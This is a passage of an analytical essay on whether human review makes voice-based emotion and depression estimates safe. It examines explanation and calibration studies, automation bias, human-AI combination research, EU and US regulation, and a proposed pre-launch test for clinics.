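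Each p-value comes from comparing one group with the group that had no explanation, so these results don't establish that adding cues improves on recordings alone, or that giving all three explanations is worse than giving two. With about 32 people per group, the p-value for a modest real effect could easily fall on either side of the significance threshold.

Users' ratings of helpfulness can be misleading when choosing software. People found the full set of explanations more helpful than none, but it did not detectably improve their answers. One participant praised the coloured bar for showing which part mattered most, and then chose the wrong emotion. Confidence was about the same in every group, so it could not be used to tell which explanations worked.

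The successful explanations may also have helped because people could apparently compare the clip with a labelled recording of the same actor saying the same words with the correct emotion. One participant, sure that a clip was angry, liked hearing how the same voice sounded when angry. Another played recordings of the likely emotions and picked the closest match. This kind of comparison would help even if no software had made an estimate.

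A clinic rarely has anything similar, but it could record patients reading a set passage while they are well and play that recording next to a later one. The therapist whose client had a cold might then hear whether the voice was only hoarse or also slower than usual.

### Why the main study hid the prediction

Zhang and Lim hid the software's predictions for the 16 scored clips from participants in the main experiment. They had shown predictions in a pilot, where people could check them as they would in real use, but found that participants might copy the prediction instead of studying the explanation. The main experiment also used only clips that the software had classified correctly and explained coherently.

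So nobody in the main experiment could follow or correct a wrong estimate. The results are evidence that some explanations can inform a listener's own judgement, but they do not show whether explanations reduce overtrust. The pilot, which is mentioned only briefly, is closer to clinical use because a clinician will normally see the estimate. If people copy the estimate without reading the explanation, the fourth premise fails however good the explanation is.

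People who read an explanation may still not use it to tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations did not measurably help people do this, and the anxiety experiments did not isolate the effect of their explanations about pauses and loudness.

### Can an explanation expose an error?

Nasr and colleagues tried to make highlights more informative by measuring loudness, pitch, jitter, shimmer and other cues in the five most important 0.15-second stretches of each clip of acted emotion. With one of their two highlighting methods, the stretches from correctly classified angry clips had an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness), compared with 0.19 for sad clips. When the software was wrong, the averages were almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.43. The researchers see this as a sign that explanations become implausible when the software makes a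 mistake.

If that held for single recordings, a listener could reject an "angry" estimate whose highlighted moments were quiet. But fear is also supposed to be loud, and correctly classified fearful clips averaged only 0.32 sones, slightly less than neutral ones at 0.35, so the same rule would lead listeners to reject correct estimates of fear. It is unclear whether the averages group misclassified clips by the emotion the actor intended or the one the software chose, and a listener would know only the software's choice. No listeners took part in the study.

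The best evidence on the third premise comes from a study of facial expressions. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) divided 280 people into seven groups and showed them 28 photographs, half of which the software had misclassified. For each photograph, participants said which emotion they saw and which emotion they thought the software would choose, without seeing its answer. Nahulanthran and colleagues counted trust as appropriate if the two answers matched when the software was right or differed when it was wrong. Someone who always expected the software to agree with them, or always expected it to disagree, would score 50%, so a higher score requires some ability to tell when the software is wrong.

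One group saw no explanations. Three groups saw standard highlighting from LIME, SHAP or saliency maps, and their trust was no more appropriate than the first group's. The other three saw facial muscle movements, such as "inner brow raised" or "lips parted", as text, outlines on the face or both. All three had more appropriate trust than the first group.

A likely reason is that people could check the explanation against the photograph. If it mentions parted lips but the mouth is closed, the software has probably misread the face. The closest equivalent for a voice would be a cue that a rater can check by listening, such as "long pauses".

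A second network produced the muscle movements from the first network's internal features and emotion scores. The movements therefore described the face as the software had processed it, not how the software had chosen the emotion. This suggests that the first premise matters less than it seems, at least for catching mistakes, because a description that a person can check may expose an error even if it is not the true reason for the estimate.

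The study still doesn't show that people would reject a wrong answer once they saw it. The measure can also count trust as appropriate when a participant wrongly predicts the software's answer. This happens if the face is sad, the software chooses anger, and the participant sees sadness but expects the software to choose fear. The groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the software. The six groups with explanations did not differ in how satisfied they were either, even though some explanations worked better than others. In Zhang and Lim's experiment, people liked an explanation that brought no detectable benefit.

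### The missing test with clinicians

No published study seems to have given clinicians estimates of depression or anxiety from speech, along with explanations, and measured whether they relied on the right estimates. Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of explanations for clinical voice software, published up to February 2025, and found that none had clinicians or other users formally evaluate the explanations. In ten of the studies, researchers judged the explanations only by whether they seemed plausible or fitted earlier findings. That invites confirmation bias, because an explanation can fit earlier findings without accurately describing how the model made its estimate.

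Researchers across healthcare have tested AI explanations on people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 such studies published by May 2024.

Doctors have since begun to review explanations of speech-based estimates, though of cognitive decline rather than emotion or mental health. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), five neurologists assessed explanations for 327 recordings, scoring whether each was clinically relevant and whether the recording supported it. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), two primary care physicians reviewed explanations for 70 recordings without seeing the software's prediction or the diagnosis. The software had classified all 70 correctly, so the review could not show how doctors would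 judge an explanation of a wrong prediction. Five other doctors tried the interface and commented on its usability and its likely effect on their decisions. The ratings in both studies measure the quality of the explanations but not doctors' reliance on the software.

Work on depression is further behind. Lyberatos and colleagues offer their feature charts as support for clinicians but do not describe testing them with any clinicians. *DepressLLM* (2025) explains its estimates by quoting significant phrases from the speaker's words, and psychiatrists helped examine its most confident errors. Clinicians can easily check a quoted phrase, but they will often have heard it already.

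A direct test would be fairly simple to run, using the two-step workflow and including some wrong estimates. One group of clinicians could see the estimates alone, a second could see them with their explanations, and a third could see them with explanations taken from other recordings, without being told of the swap. If the swapped explanations persuaded clinicians as well as the real ones did, the clinicians would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its description of the voice.

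## Confidence scores and the order of judgement

Even with an explanation, the rater still has to work out whether an estimate is wrong. A confidence score could save them some of that work. If the screen shows "depressed, 80% sure" for one caller and "depressed, 55% sure" for another, the rater has a reason to rely on the software for the first and on their own judgement for the second.

Confidence scores help raters only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 estimates marked 80% sure are right. If only 60 are right, the label can lead raters to overtrust the software. A rater who would have judged 70 of those 100 recordings correctly working alone, but who believes the label and follows the software, will get ten fewer right.

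Besides being calibrated, confidence scores need to show which estimates are more likely to be right. Software that is right on 70 of 100 recordings could mark every estimate as 70% sure, which would be perfectly calibrated but no help with any particular recording. Suppose instead that it marks 50 estimates as 90% sure and is right on 45, and marks the other 50 as 50% sure and is right on 25. It is still calibrated and right on 70. But a rater who is right 60% of the time can now follow the confident estimates and use their own judgement for the rest, which gives 45 + 30 = 75 right answers.

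Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting estimates into groups with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of estimates in group $g$ and $n$ is the total. For the 100 estimates marked 80% of which 60 were right, the error is 0.20.

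### When listeners disagree

Suppose six of ten listeners call a clip sad and four call it neutral. Ideal software should be 100% sure that the clip is sad if the majority's label counts as the truth, but only 60% sure if the truth is whatever the next listener would say. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that calibration error has no clear meaning when labellers genuinely disagree, because no single label is correct. The paper instead scores the software against a label drawn at random from those that people gave, which makes 60% the right answer. Software calibrated to majority labels would look overconfident on this test.

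Careless labelling explains only part of this disagreement. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that listeners perceive the same voice differently, and that majority voting discards these differences. For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four people relabelled samples from two collections of emotional dialogue, and the results led the researchers to question whether one label per utterance is valid.

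An estimate can also be uncertain because the software was trained on too little relevant data, for example few speakers with a certain accent. More training recordings should fix that, but they won't make an ambiguous voice less ambiguous. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) cites evidence from facial expressions that the ambiguity of an expression tracks disagreement between labellers and does not shrink as data grow. A score of "60%" alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. A counsellor who knows an accent well could reasonably overrule software trained on few examples of it. If the voice itself is ambiguous, replaying the clip is unlikely to settle anything, and the counsellor would do better to ask the speaker.

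Depression models have a different version of this problem. Someone might score 9 on the PHQ-9 on Monday and 11 on Thursday, on either side of the usual threshold, without sounding any different.

### How well calibrated speech models are

Developers can train a model on the full spread of listeners' labels instead of only the most common one. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this brought a speech model's output closer to the listeners' spread, although the recordings listeners disagreed about most remained hard to classify.

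Lin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Emotion as a Distribution*, built a model that uses both sound and words. It reports an emotion category with a confidence score, and a map of 81 squares showing how probability is spread over degrees of pleasantness and arousal. They tested it on acted dialogues, using only speakers whose voices were not in the training data.

The category confidences were badly inflated, with a calibration error of about 0.20. A correction called temperature scaling cut the error to about 0.02. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here about 2.7, before converting them to probabilities. If the model had given "sad" 95% and split the rest evenly among the other three emotions, the corrected figure would be about 60%. The correction doesn't change the label or the model's accuracy, but a rater would treat 95% and 60% very differently.

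The map is less useful as a warning that the category may be wrong, because it was almost as spread out when the category was right. Its spread also correlated only weakly (about 0.09) with listeners' disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained the map with the same spread, which they chose, for every recording, so a wide spread is poor evidence that the speaker has mixed feelings.

For depression and anxiety, the model of Norbury and colleagues was already well calibrated on people it had not been trained on. In both studies, however, the new speakers came from the same pool as the old ones, whereas a clinic's patients come from a different one. A change in how common depression is can ruin calibration by itself. Suppose a model is well calibrated on volunteers, 45% of whom have depression. A voice it correctly scores at 80% among them should score only about 35% in primary care, where 10%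 have depression, even if depressed people sound exactly the same in both places.

Some researchers replace the single label with a list that should contain the right one, for example, 90% of the time. The method, conformal prediction, uses recordings with known labels to find a probability threshold that the right emotion met in at least 90% of cases. If the threshold is 8%, the software lists every emotion to which the model gives a probability of 8% or more. Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, did this with five small networks that were only 32–43% accurate. To reach 90%, the lists had to include about 4 to 4.6 of the six emotions on average. A list such as "sad, neutral, frustrated or happy" reflects the model's uncertainty, but a counsellor can't do much with it.

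More accurate models would give shorter lists, but the guarantee holds only if new recordings resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Yu and colleagues set the threshold on one collection of actors' recordings and tested it on another, the lists contained the right emotion less often than guaranteed. A modified method restored the rate but didn't control the length of the lists. *Conformal Depression Prediction* (2024) uses the same idea to put a range around estimates of depression severity, though it makes those estimates from faces. A range might suit voice scores well, since "PHQ-9 between 6 and 15" clearly shows that the software can't tell mild from moderate symptoms.

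### Withholding an estimate

Software can also withhold an estimate when its confidence is low. *Feature Selection Enhancement and Feature Space Visualization for Speech-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) reached over 90% accuracy on acted speech by rejecting about half of the samples. Gains are smaller on harder material. When Lin and colleagues withheld the 20% of estimates with the most spread-out maps, accuracy on the rest rose from 70.5% to 74.3%. These figures imply that the withheld estimates were right about 55% of the time, far better than guessing among four emotions. A rater would therefore lose much useful information along with the errors.

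*DepressLLM*, which uses written accounts rather than speech, achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage. It was right on 72.8% of 740 people, and on 80.0% of the roughly two-thirds for whom a calibrated confidence score passed a threshold. These figures imply only about 58% accuracy on the rest, so withholding those estimates sacrificed little. Filtering by the model's self-reported confidence worked badly, and performance fell as the threshold rose. This is a reason for caution when asking an audio language model how sure it is, though the result may not carry over exactly.

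Withholding results doesn't necessarily protect the people the software works worst for. According to the supplement to *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, men made up 27% of the people for whom Kintsugi's tool gave no result, about the same as their share of the training data. So the tool apparently did not withhold results from men more often, even though it was less sensitive for them.

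A clinic also has to decide how staff should respond to "no result". If busy staff treat it as a low-risk score, they will be reassured about a patient whose risk the software could not estimate with enough confidence.

### How people respond to stated confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a scripted "AI" with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The researchers called it calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice and by two points after miscalibrated advice.

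The design produces part of this gap. Calibration normally describes a whole set of estimates, and well-calibrated software with 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five. In this experiment, anyone who followed high-confidence advice and ignored low-confidence advice would do well on every "calibrated" puzzle and badly on the "miscalibrated" ones, without noticing how reliable the software was. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles. The experiment is better evidence that people follow the confidence label. The published odds imply that participants abandoned roughly a third of their correct first answers after high-confidence wrong advice, and about an eighth after low-confidence wrong advice. They also rejected most of the correct advice that came with low confidence.

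In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American health professionals, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. When an AI suggestion had a confidence score below 90%, participants took longer and reported less trust and agreement than when it had no score. Higher scores did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.169), although the paper's abstract says they increased it substantially.

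Diagnoses were less accurate when the confidence score was high, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance. They report a drop of 1.5 percentage points for high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low scores (p = 0.675). These two coefficients were probably swapped, because one is more than thirty times as precise as the other as printed, while the precision is nearly equal for every other outcome. If they were swapped, high confidence went with a drop of 8.7 points, which would matter in a clinic. That still wouldn't prove over-reliance, because the score depended on the image and everyone first saw the suggestions without scores. Images that the software finds hard may also look ambiguous to a radiologist, who would then trust the suggestion less even without reading the score.

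*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study what happens to users' trust after an AI is confidently wrong. Participants saw a trivia question with an invented premise, so that they couldn't know the answer, along with an AI's answer and its confidence. They bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right, and were then told whether it was. One group played 60 ordinary rounds. Another played ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of 70–100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds.

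The five confident errors lowered the average bet from about seven cents to five. By the last 20 rounds, participants who had seen them had relearned to judge the AI's answers almost as well as the control group (90% right against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). A single confident error had no statistically significant effect. Correct answers given with low confidence reduced trust less than confident errors did. In a version with two types of question, confident errors on one type also lowered bets on the other. This suggests that a few confident but obviously wrong anxiety scores could make a clinician discount the same product's depression scores.

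Some of this caution was reasonable, since five confident errors in a row are evidence that something is wrong. It became undertrust only as more good rounds followed. The game also made the errors unusually surprising, because participants had learned from ordinary rounds that every answer with a confidence above 55% was right. Users of well-calibrated software would already have seen some of its 80% estimates turn out wrong.

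People would probably follow confidence labels on voice estimates as well, since reading "high confidence" takes no skill at listening. They may still resist accusations, as people tended to do in the lie-detection experiment even when the AI was very confident. The slow recovery of trust is less likely to occur with voice estimates, because Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed the truth after every bet, whereas a counsellor seldom learns whether a voice score was right. Counsellors may therefore trust an overconfident tool too much for years.

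Designers could also show less detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing fine-grained AI signals with a few bands, with thresholds chosen to offset people's known biases. This uses bands more carefully than labelling scores "Good" and "Excellent" does, but to choose the right thresholds for voice scores, someone would first have to measure how clinicians misread them.

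### Who judges first

Researchers use the two-step workflow to measure reliance, but it may also change reliance. People who must answer before seeing the estimate have at least thought about the case. They may also anchor on their answer and defend it, which makes them less likely to follow the estimate, whether it is right or wrong.

In the earlier example of 100 recordings, the rater made 20 helpful switches and nine harmful ones, and finished with 71 right answers. If anchoring cut these switches to ten and five, the rater would follow fewer wrong estimates but finish with only 65 right answers. Resisting the software's right and wrong estimates alike lowers accuracy whenever the software is right in most disagreements.

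The best-known evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion comes from Buçinca and colleagues (2021). They tried to force reflection by making people wait for the suggestion, letting them choose whether to see it, or having them answer first. According to *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), answering first reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did, and also lowered reported trust.

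Spillner and colleagues then found the opposite. They asked 298 people to predict from grades and personal details whether university students would graduate or drop out, a task that involved no listening. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest gave their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, those who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up with its answer, compared with those who saw it immediately. They also took longer, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Their accuracy rose from 67% before they saw the prediction to 73% afterwards, the same as the AI's.

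The comparison was randomised, so the result can't be put down to differences between participants. But it rests on four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and the stakes were imaginary. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to advice. They recommend the two-step workflow for studying how people and software complement each other. For later use in practice they recommend showing the estimate from the start, though one experiment is weak support for this.

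Experts seem to react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, according to Spillner and colleagues. Radiologists who answered first found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among those who saw its findings immediately, though a gap that size could be chance in such a small group (p = 0.11). They also rated it much lower for speed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews similar studies and concludes that answering first helps reduce over-reliance, but that experts who do so use AI advice less even when the AI is more accurate than they are. The results may differ because experts have reasons to defend a first answer and people guessing Portuguese students' grades have few, but this is only a guess because the studies differ in so many other ways.

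Whether people should answer before seeing the AI's estimate may depend on the person and the case. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a case, and used those likelihoods to adjust what people saw or when they saw it. This reduced overtrust without causing undertrust. To do the same for speech, a service would need a record of which voices each rater tends to misjudge.

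*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by hiding the estimate from the person judging. A person and the software assess each case independently, and a human makes the final choice without the AI's influence. A counselling service could do something similar by sending disagreements to a second rater who hears the recording without seeing either verdict. That rater can't anchor on the estimate, but the service has to pay for their time.

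### Before or after listening

Listening raises issues that none of these experiments covered. A radiologist can go back and forth between an image and a suggestion, but a rater hears a recording in sequence. A rater who has already read "anxious" may hear the first long pause as fear and every later pause as confirmation. If that happens, the estimate changes what raters hear as well as what they conclude, and answering before seeing it would protect them more than it does with tables of grades. An experiment could test this by showing the same wrong estimates to one group before the recording and to another after it, and comparing both with a group that never sees an estimate.

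The extra time needed to record a judgement before seeing the software's score depends on the job. A rater who has to hear a five-minute recording anyway spends only a few more seconds writing down a first judgement. A therapist can do the same at the end of a session and then open the voice score. But a helpline with sixty messages waiting uses the software to decide which to play first. If the counsellor had to judge every message before seeing its score, they would have to play them all first, and the scores could no longer be used to choose the order.

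## Human review as a safeguard in deployment

A counsellor who plays a helpline's messages in the order the software suggests still decides what to do about each caller. A common defence of such software is that it only makes estimates, and the professional who decides can stop a wrong one before it harms anyone. This works if the professional has information the software lacks, can tell when the estimate is wrong, has the time and authority to overrule it, and actually does so.

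### What a reviewer can catch

After an hour's session, a therapist knows a lot that a voice score leaves out, such as how the client has been sleeping and whether they have a cold. A counsellor with a ranked list of messages knows nothing about the callers at the bottom, because nobody has listened to their messages yet. An employer looking at a wellbeing app's results may have only the score.

Even a well-informed reviewer can't correct errors they never see. With Kintsugi's accuracy, software would flag 305 of 1,000 primary-care patients, 234 of them wrongly, and would miss 29 who are depressed. If doctors looked into every flag and never made a mistake, they would clear all 234 false alarms but find none of the 29. The clinic could truthfully say that a doctor reviews every flag, even though nobody would have reviewed the other 695 patients.

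Of the conditions that human review depends on, reviewers' ability to recognise errors has the most evidence against it. Even very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions. Neither explanations nor confidence scores have reliably helped people tell good advice from bad.

Human review takes time, and clinics often buy software to save time. Questioning 305 flagged patients for five minutes each takes about 25 hours. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that even skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them, and that organisations signal to staff that checking is unnecessary when they treat AI as authoritative. The paper is about language models, but its argument applies at least as well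 to a score that nobody can check by ear.

Reviewers can also have the authority to overrule the system only on paper. A school counsellor who overrules a suicide-risk flag will have to explain that decision if the student is later hurt, whereas one who follows a false flag rarely has to explain anything. When there is no flag, the counsellor has an incentive to do nothing, because they can cite the absence of a flag as the reason. No study in this field has measured how strong these incentives are, but a clinic can easily ask its staff what they think would happen to them if they overruled the system and were wrong.

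People who can overrule the software don't always do so. The clinicians in the crisis-call experiment were free to ignore its recommendations, but its bias still affected whether they called the police. Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for over-reliance outside the laboratory, in 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Reports of people relying on AI without adequate checks became more common between 2015 and 2025, along with AI incidents in general. Language models labelled the reports, and the database contains only reported incidents, so the data show that review fails in practice but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

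### Do people and software do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks varied widely, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

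On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64. For a clinic choosing between voice software with human review and no software, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and that result is encouraging. The shortfall against the better of the two shows that a person with the final say does not, on average, keep the software's right answers and remove its wrong ones.

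The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
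| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The meta-analysis suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but it was not tested. If this is right, human review adds most when the software is weaker than the reviewer.

It is unclear which row of the table a clinic's results would resemble. In the anxiety experiments, raters ranked speakers more accurately than the software did, although they had seen its scores. Answering the question for depression would require comparing clinicians and software on the same patients.

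In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and gave a reason for the disappointing average. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

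When people received both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone by 0.31. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People plausibly need to see outcomes to learn which explanations go with mistakes, but the comparison is between different studies, and none of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

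Clinics that use voice software mostly resemble the studies without feedback, because staff seldom learn whether a score was right.

### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 5*, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields says the ban mainly aims to prevent intrusive and discriminatory treatment where one side has power over the other. The ban took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that they had announced no action a year after the ban took effect.

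Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the medical exception does not cover software intended to detect burnout or depression at work. An employer therefore can't make a mood app lawful just by calling it a health measure.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", which places extra duties on the companies that sell and use it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a call centre that analyses customers' voices for anger or satisfaction. A company may therefore analyse the customer's voice on a call, under strict conditions, but not its own employee's.

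An estimate of depression is harder to classify. Under the draft, identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but software is high-risk if it infers health information from biometric data and sorts people accordingly. The draft's example is a system that detects early signs of disease from the way patients walk, and software that sorts patients by signs of depression in their voices looks very similar. Both categories depend on biometric data, so a product that analyses only a transcript might fall outside them. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

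The draft states that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved. The exemption for software that only improves the result of a completed human task excludes profiling, and EU data-protection law counts automated predictions about a person's health as profiling. The exemption would therefore not cover these predictions, even if a vendor argued that it describes a two-step workflow.

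The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it. The article does not set a test of whether they override the system when they should.

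These oversight duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff, so organisations now have to support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Act's transparency duties generally began on 2 August 2026. These include telling people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

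Illinois went further for therapists with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect emotions or mental states. It also forbids AI-generated treatment plans unless the professional reviews and approves them. Legislators accepted review as a safeguard for treatment plans but not for emotion detection. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it does not stop a psychiatrist or a primary care doctor from using a voice score.

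US federal law exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse signals acquired by a device. Software that searches a voice recording for signs of depression most likely fails this second condition, even if the professional can examine the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but these conditions are in the statute. A company can still avoid device regulation by selling a low-risk product for general wellness and making no claims about disease.

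| Rule | Applies in December 2026? | Requires evidence of how reviewers behave? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Yes | No, since review does not lift the ban |
| EU oversight article | Not yet | Not explicitly; reviewers must be able to override |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes | No |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Yes | No; reviewers must be able to check the basis |
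| US device rules for some radiology software | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that such a requirement is workable. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA regulations require tests showing that it improves the performance of the people who read the images. There appears to be no equivalent requirement for voice software.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify another weakness of the European approach. The Act gives providers much of the responsibility for making reviewers aware of automation bias, but many causes of that bias are in the workplace. For example, a vendor that adds an on-screen warning still can't control how much time a counsellor has for each caller.

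### Review, screening or prohibition

The case for using these tools with review is strongest when the reviewer knows the patient well. *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (Correll, 2026) describes a decision-support system that Correll, a psychiatrist, is helping to develop. It could update its suggestions using a patient's records and speech during the visit. When it has too little information, it is not allowed to recommend a treatment and must ask questions instead, such as whether the patient has ever been manic. This is a good design for review because a doctor can supply requested information much more easily than notice a wrong conclusion.

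Correll also reports an analysis of 40,000 patients, done with the Mayo Clinic, in which patients had better outcomes when their clinicians' past choices matched what the system now suggests. Patients who are easier to treat may be more likely to get the standard choice, so this doesn't establish that the suggestions are better. The analysis also can't show how clinicians would respond to a wrong suggestion. Correll says it is still an open question whether clinicians will use the system at all.

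A more cautious approach is to use a score only to prompt further questions. This is easier for the reviewing doctor, who doesn't have to recognise a false flag because a five-minute questionnaire will usually reveal it. But it doesn't help the patients whom the software misses, and staff may come to treat the absence of a flag as a negative test result.

Only one of the two arguments for prohibition depends on accuracy, and better software could eventually overcome it. The European Commission cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, its lack of specificity and its failure to generalise. Evidence that these tools help patients is also scarce. Krautz and colleagues cite a review of 308 prediction models in psychiatry, only one of which had been formally assessed for usefulness in practice. The review predates 2025 and most of the models did not use voice, but the burden of proof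 is on the sellers.

Human review by a manager could not resolve the power imbalance in workplace voice checks. An employee may feel unable to refuse the check, and the manager who reviews the result has a stake in it and no clinical training. More accurate software would make this worse, because the manager would learn more about the employee's emotions and mental health.

Prohibition also blocks good uses. In Illinois, a therapist who has known a client for years may not use a voice score, but a primary care doctor who has eight minutes with a patient may. If the safeguard is the reviewer's knowledge of the person, this is backwards. The law's defenders could reply that a flat rule is easy to enforce and that therapy clients need to be sure nobody is scoring their voices.

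The case for prohibiting these estimates in workplaces is convincing, because reviewers there meet almost none of the conditions on which the argument for human review depends. In clinics, the evidence best supports using scores only to prompt questions, provided that somebody tests how staff respond to them.

### A test before launch

A test of human review should measure what staff do, using recordings from the clinic's own patients. Suppose ten clinicians hear 120 short recordings and decide after each one whether they would give the patient a PHQ-9. Interviews have established which patients are depressed. The AI flagged 30 of the 60 recordings of depressed patients and 30 of the 60 recordings of other patients, so the clinicians encounter 30 missed cases and 30 false alarms.

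The reviewers first judge a random half of the recordings without the software, so that its estimates can't influence those judgments. For the other half, they record a decision, see the software's estimate and decide again. The clinic then weights the results by how common each kind of patient is. The percentages below are invented, and the numbers of patients are calculated from Kintsugi's accuracy.

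| Kind of patient | Number per 1,000 | Questioned without the estimate | Questioned with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 71 | 60% | 85% |
| Depressed, not flagged | 29 | 60% | 30% |
| Not depressed, flagged | 234 | 20% | 50% |
| Not depressed, not flagged | 666 | 20% | 10% |

Without the software, staff would question 240 patients and reach 60 of the 100 who are depressed. With it, they would question 253 and reach 69, an overall improvement. But among the 29 depressed patients whom the software missed, staff would reach nine instead of 17, so eight people would lose help they would have got without it.

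The clinic could require doctors to ask any question they would otherwise have asked, even when the AI raises no flag. If staff followed this rule, they would reach 78 depressed patients but would have to give 75 more questionnaires. The need for the rule is visible only in the second row of the table.

The test would take each clinician a few hours. With 150 judgements in each cell, the drop from 60% to 30% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, or somewhat more because judgements by the same clinician tend to be similar. The interviews would cost the most. Finding 30 depressed patients whom the software misses requires about 100 depressed patients, and finding 30 false flags requires about 115 patients without depression. A small clinic can't do this alone, so a vendor or hospital network would have to pay for it.

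The clinic should also report results by speaker group. Kintsugi's tool missed a larger share of high scorers among men than among women, and the table would not show whether clinicians made up for this. If only ten of the 30 missed patients were men, the margin of error for them would be about 19 points, so the clinic could detect a very large drop but not a modest difference. The clinic would need to recruit extra speakers for accents and languages that the software's developers hardly covered.

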